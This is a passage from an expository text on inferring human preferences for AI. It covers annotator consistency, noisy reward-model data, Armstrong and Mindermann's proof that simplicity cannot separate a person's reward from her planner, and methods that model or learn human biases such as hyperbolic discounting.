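The first test gives a rough estimate of how many choices express a lasting preference. Suppose an annotator always repeats her choice when she has a preference and tosses a coin when she doesn't. If she has a preference on a share s of the pairs, she repeats her choice on s + (1 − s)/2 of them. An annotator who repeats 80% of her choices therefore has a preference on 60% of the pairs. To find annotators who consistently misunderstand a word such as "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

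They also report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Selecting consistent annotators may therefore partly mean selecting severe ones, and the new verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people value.

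If annotators answer at random, their errors may average out. Wu tested this by reversing randomly chosen choices in the HH-RLHF dataset before training two reward models. With 30% of choices reversed, which on average has the same effect as replacing 60% with coin tosses, the smaller model still predicted more than 61% of held-out choices. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of choices were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at 33%. A reward model can therefore still learn from data with many random answers, but a developer who checks only its accuracy may not notice how much the gap between its scores has shrunk. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as those caused by annotators reacting to alarming technical words.

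Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable choice can still be informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Most of their evidence comes from people scoring one item at a time. A person whose scores drift between sessions might still choose the same answer each time when shown two side by side.

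Another reply is that annotators have recognisable ways of explaining themselves. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each verdict. A classifier identified the annotator from one verdict and its explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 verdicts and their explanations, with much of the influence of the judged sentences removed, it was right 96.4% of the time. If these people had improvised each explanation from scratch, they would have been much harder to tell apart.

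However, some of this consistency is only writing style. A classifier using surface features, such as an explanation's length, could identify the annotator from a single explanation 50.2% of the time. The task also has little to do with values. And people can be consistently wrong about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have been if they had praised the fabric of the right-hand pair every time.

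To check a stated reason, a developer can change the attribute it mentions and ask again. She could rewrite the snarky reply to the flurk question in a friendly tone, without changing its length or content, and see whether the annotator still prefers the other reply. The annotator's comment makes this practical because the two replies differ in many ways, and the comment tells her which one to test. If the comment was wrong, she has wasted one comparison. If she had instead used it to generate new data, as Peng and colleagues do, she could have added dozens of comparisons that misrepresent what the annotator would choose.

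## The shortest account of a person's behaviour: why simplicity does not reveal values

Suppose a woman tells everyone that she is on a diet, but eats cake whenever someone offers it. She may value her health and give in to temptation, or she may value cake and want people to think she is disciplined. Both accounts predict everything she does, including what she says about dieting. But an assistant would keep cake out of the house if it believed the first account and buy more if it believed the second.

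Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. If π is her policy, then

p(R) = π

Everything that makes her irrational, such as impulsiveness or forgetfulness, belongs to the planner. The methods in earlier sections assumed a planner, usually the Boltzmann rule, and solved for the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat both as unknown. To make the analyst's task as easy as possible, they assume he knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. He can already predict her perfectly, so watching her longer would teach him nothing.

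### Any reward fits any behaviour

Let p be a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, including one on which she detests cake, so her behaviour rules out none of them.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Nobody can calculate this without P(p), a prior over the ways in which people might be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

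When the analyst knows the planner, the remaining ambiguities, such as potential shaping, are milder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. This doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can ignore it in every environment.

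An assistant might try to limit the damage instead. Suppose it can stock the kitchen with cake or fruit, and the value of each to her could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If it buys cake and she wanted fruit, she could lose as much as 2. If it tosses a coin, she loses at most 1 on average, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

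### Why the silliest explanations are short

Explaining behaviour with a planner that ignores the reward seems contrived, and the usual way to rule out contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. This is the same idea as description length in an earlier section, but with programs instead of English. The analyst looks for the pair (p, R) that has the shortest program among the pairs that produce π.

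No pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Anyone who has a program for the pair can add an instruction to apply p to R, and the result is a program for π. If that instruction takes 20 bits, then

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − 20

But some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
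| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does what she hates most |

Each pair consists of a program for π and a short wrapper. In the greedy pair, for example, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, while the planner loops through the actions and keeps the best. Suppose the shortest program for her policy takes a million bits and a wrapper takes 30. Then no pair can take fewer than 999,980 bits, and each of these pairs takes at most 1,000,030, so they are all within 50 bits of the shortest possible pair.

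Simplicity also has trouble telling a sensible pair from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and a program can convert one into the other by flipping two signs. If the sensible account is that the woman values her health but yields to temptation, its negation is that she wants to ruin her health but nearly always acts against that wish, except when she eats cake.

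Negation isn't always so contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls instead of folding. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think he has the stronger hand because he seems confident. In that one hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could read the algorithm in her head and found it calculating odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted money. But we would first have to know which part of the algorithm represented the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain that way.

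### What counts as a reasonable language

The length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. To exclude such languages, they call a language c-reasonable if converting any pair into one of the three absurd pairs, or into its own negation, adds at most c bits, and they require c to be small. Ordinary programming languages should meet this condition, since the conversions need little more than a loop, a comparison and a minus sign. How small c must be is a matter of intuition. But a designer who gave the sensible pair a one-character name would need to know which pair was sensible, so the language would already contain the answer.

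A critic could object that a pair can be close to the shortest and still be much less probable. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a gap of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, so an analyst could be very confident in the sensible pair if it happened to be the shortest. But a gap this small may come from the choice of language. A language whose basic search command finds the minimum instead of the maximum might favour the negated pair by the same 10 bits. Ten new comparisons were enough to overturn the 7-bit advantage that "longer" had over "more accurate" as an explanation of annotators' choices, but no new behaviour could overturn the advantage here, because the pairs all predict the same behaviour.

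Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One alternative adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair may have to run the policy once for each available action, but with 100 actions that adds only 6.6 bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a program that avoids most of the delay. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be of similar size excludes all three pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half would still meet this requirement.

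### What is proved and what is conjectured

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour, given some planner | Proved |
| The three absurd pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| A pair and its negation are within c bits of each other | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The sensible pair is much longer than the shortest | Conjectured |

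The conjecture matters because without it the sensible pair might still be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann can't state it precisely, since a formal definition of "sensible" would nearly solve the whole problem. They use the word for pairs that match human judgements about who is being irrational and how.

Their case begins with the complexity of human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to get such details right for each individual. But the woman's policy is complicated too, because her brain is. Their case works only if the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program for her behaviour, and the complexity of bias doesn't show that it is. Her brain may contain something like a planner acting on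 a reward. If so, the shortest program for her behaviour might consist of just those two parts, and each absurd pair would be that program plus a wrapper.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. We can use the pair to calculate how much she loses through bias in every situation. The absurd pairs give trivial answers, with no loss for the first two and a loss of 1 at every step for the third. People's judgements about rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order in which questions are asked, so a sensible pair must specify whose judgement it follows.

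But more information doesn't always require a longer program. The shortest program that prints a billion digits of pi is far shorter than the digits, yet it contains a formula that doesn't appear in them. Treating her losses from bias as a second output repairs the argument. If calculating them takes 200,000 bits beyond the shortest program for her behaviour, then the sensible pair is about 200,000 bits longer than the absurd ones. If that program already keeps her wants and her biases separate, the difference is almost zero. So the repaired argument depends on the same unknown fact about her brain.

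As further evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour. This is weak evidence, because none of them had the shortest program for anyone's behaviour, only limited observations of that behaviour.

The same argument seems to apply to physics, where relying on simplicity has been very successful. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and an absurd pair, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will ever happen, would be only slightly longer than the shortest pair. The choice matters more for the woman because her assistant would have to act in opposite ways under two accounts that agree about everything she could do, while physical theories that agree about every possible experiment are interchangeable for nearly every purpose.

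The conjecture may therefore be false, and favouring simplicity might lead an analyst to the mechanisms that actually produce her behaviour. He would more likely find cravings, habits, plans and a concern for what other people think, all affecting one another, than separate parts marked "reward" and "planner". He would still have to decide his original question, whether the craving for cake is something she values or something that gets in the way.

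### Labelled examples of wanting

People judge one another's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can learn from behaviour alone.

Some simple assumptions don't exclude enough pairs. For example, we might assume that people get much more of what they want than they would by acting at random. That excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs but not the greedy one, because under that pair the woman gets everything she wants.

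A more promising reply is that nobody needs a formula. An apprentice learns what a mechanic means by an engine "running rough" by hearing him say it about many engines, and ends up with a concept that is usable but unclear in borderline cases. Similarly, people could label many episodes of behaviour with "she wants a walk" or "she wants to be accepted", and a learner could pick up the concept of wanting without dividing anyone into a planner and a reward.

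This is consistent with the theorem, because the labels are evidence beyond the behaviour. The number of labels needed depends on what the learner assumes. A learner that assumed only simplicity could keep an absurd account and store each yes-or-no label as an exception, at about one bit each. If the sensible account were 200,000 bits longer, the learner would need about 200,000 labels before the sensible account became shorter. A learner with assumptions closer to ours would need far fewer. People also have to supply the labels, and they will agree more readily about walks than about a dieter's cake.

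### A menu of biases

The most direct way to supply P(p) is to list some plausible biases and give each a prior probability. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Their motivating example is a woman who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats her lapses as noise could predict her behaviour well and still infer the wrong values.

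Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone, a doughnut is worth 4, and k = 1. The doughnut shop is 3 steps away, and the café is 2 steps beyond it. At the start, the café is worth 10/6 = 1.67 to her and the doughnut 4/4 = 1, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive, because she didn't foresee that she would do this. A sophisticated person with the same tastes knows that if she takes the short route she will end up with a doughnut, which is worth 1 to her now. If an 8-step route to the café avoids the shop, a meal reached that way is worth 10/9 = 1.11 to her now, so she takes the longer route.

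The method gives every combination of tastes, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or neither) a prior probability, then updates these probabilities using the person's route. In one test, a simulated walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two walks and took a detour to the café on another. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Allowing for temptation can therefore overturn the obvious inference, but the support for the café was weak, since both figures are close to an even split.

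Another 120 people explained single walks after seeing the walker choose the café twice and knowing that the walker was well informed. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the naive route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. A further 71 people saw one of the walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. They suggested a false belief or a simple preference more often than temptation, for example that the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation.

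The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the method excludes indifferent and negated planners. The researchers chose which biases to allow and checked the results against other people's intuitions. That is reasonable for choices about doughnuts, but any mistakes people make about one another carry over into the results.

### Learning the planner

A fixed list of biases can't include one that nobody has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, since someone who always minimises the negative of her reward is also consistent. So they also tried assuming either that the analyst knows the true reward in some of the environments or that the person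 is close to optimal. For the second, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plans earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the person's actions after the walls had moved.

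| Method | True reward earned, average over all twelve | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume she is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume she is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

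The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without an assumption about rationality, the method predicted actions better than any other, so a developer who chose by predictive accuracy would have picked it. It was nevertheless the worst of these methods, because it learned almost nothing about what each person wanted and earned the same 2.6% for all twelve people.

Learning the planner also reduced performance, because a neural network plans only approximately. For the optimal person, an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% when the person was Boltzmann-rational, so exact planning is little use when it assumes the wrong model of the person. Most of the simulated people were also near-optimal, which favoured the method that assumed they were.

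*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner. A network learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of person. In another test, a simulated robot arm only gestured towards the place where it wanted an object. A robot trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

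The network also worked for arms that reliably reached for the wrong place, such as a point offset from the goal. Behaviour that systematically misses its target can therefore still reveal the target if labels are available. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that the people it is later applied to behave like those in the training data. The robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, and the labels were easy to produce because the simulator already contained the reward. To apply the method to the woman and her cake, somebody would have to supply the true rewards of many people like her.

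In a few real settings the reward is fairly obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tennis player serving, and assumes that she gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on what she might believe, the analyst can infer her beliefs about where to serve, instead of inferring her reward.

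### People who are still learning

Someone may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers, and compares two assumptions about her. If her average loss per choice merely shrinks towards zero, an observer can do nearly as well as she does by treating her latest choice as the best one, but no method is guaranteed to work out how much better it is than the rest. If she instead follows the Boltzmann rule with reward estimates that converge on the true values, an observer who knows β and fixes the rewards' total can eventually work out their sizes from how often she makes each choice. The data could be the same in both cases, so the observer's stronger conclusion in the second case comes from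 the stronger assumption.

A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two prizes is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn her preference.

If a person doesn't know about his own bias, it may be impossible to detect from his choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers users who repeatedly choose between options that either succeed or fail, and who sometimes misperceive the result. Suppose a diet plan works in 40% of weeks, but a user mistakes half of her failures for successes. The plan then seems to work 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% of the time. She will make the same choices as a user who sees her results correctly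 and whose plan works 70% of the time. With simulated users, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user could tell the two types apart no better than chance.

Intervening can help an observer identify some biases. A user with confirmation bias dismisses more failures the more confident she already is. Biechy and colleagues had the observer force an option to fail repeatedly. Unbiased users soon gave it up, while biased ones kept choosing it. The two types became almost fully distinguishable within 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choice, and within 27 when users chose freely. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on the user's beliefs. Biechy and colleagues also say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. The test distinguishes only between the two types in their model, so a user who kept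 choosing a failing diet because she enjoyed the food would look biased.
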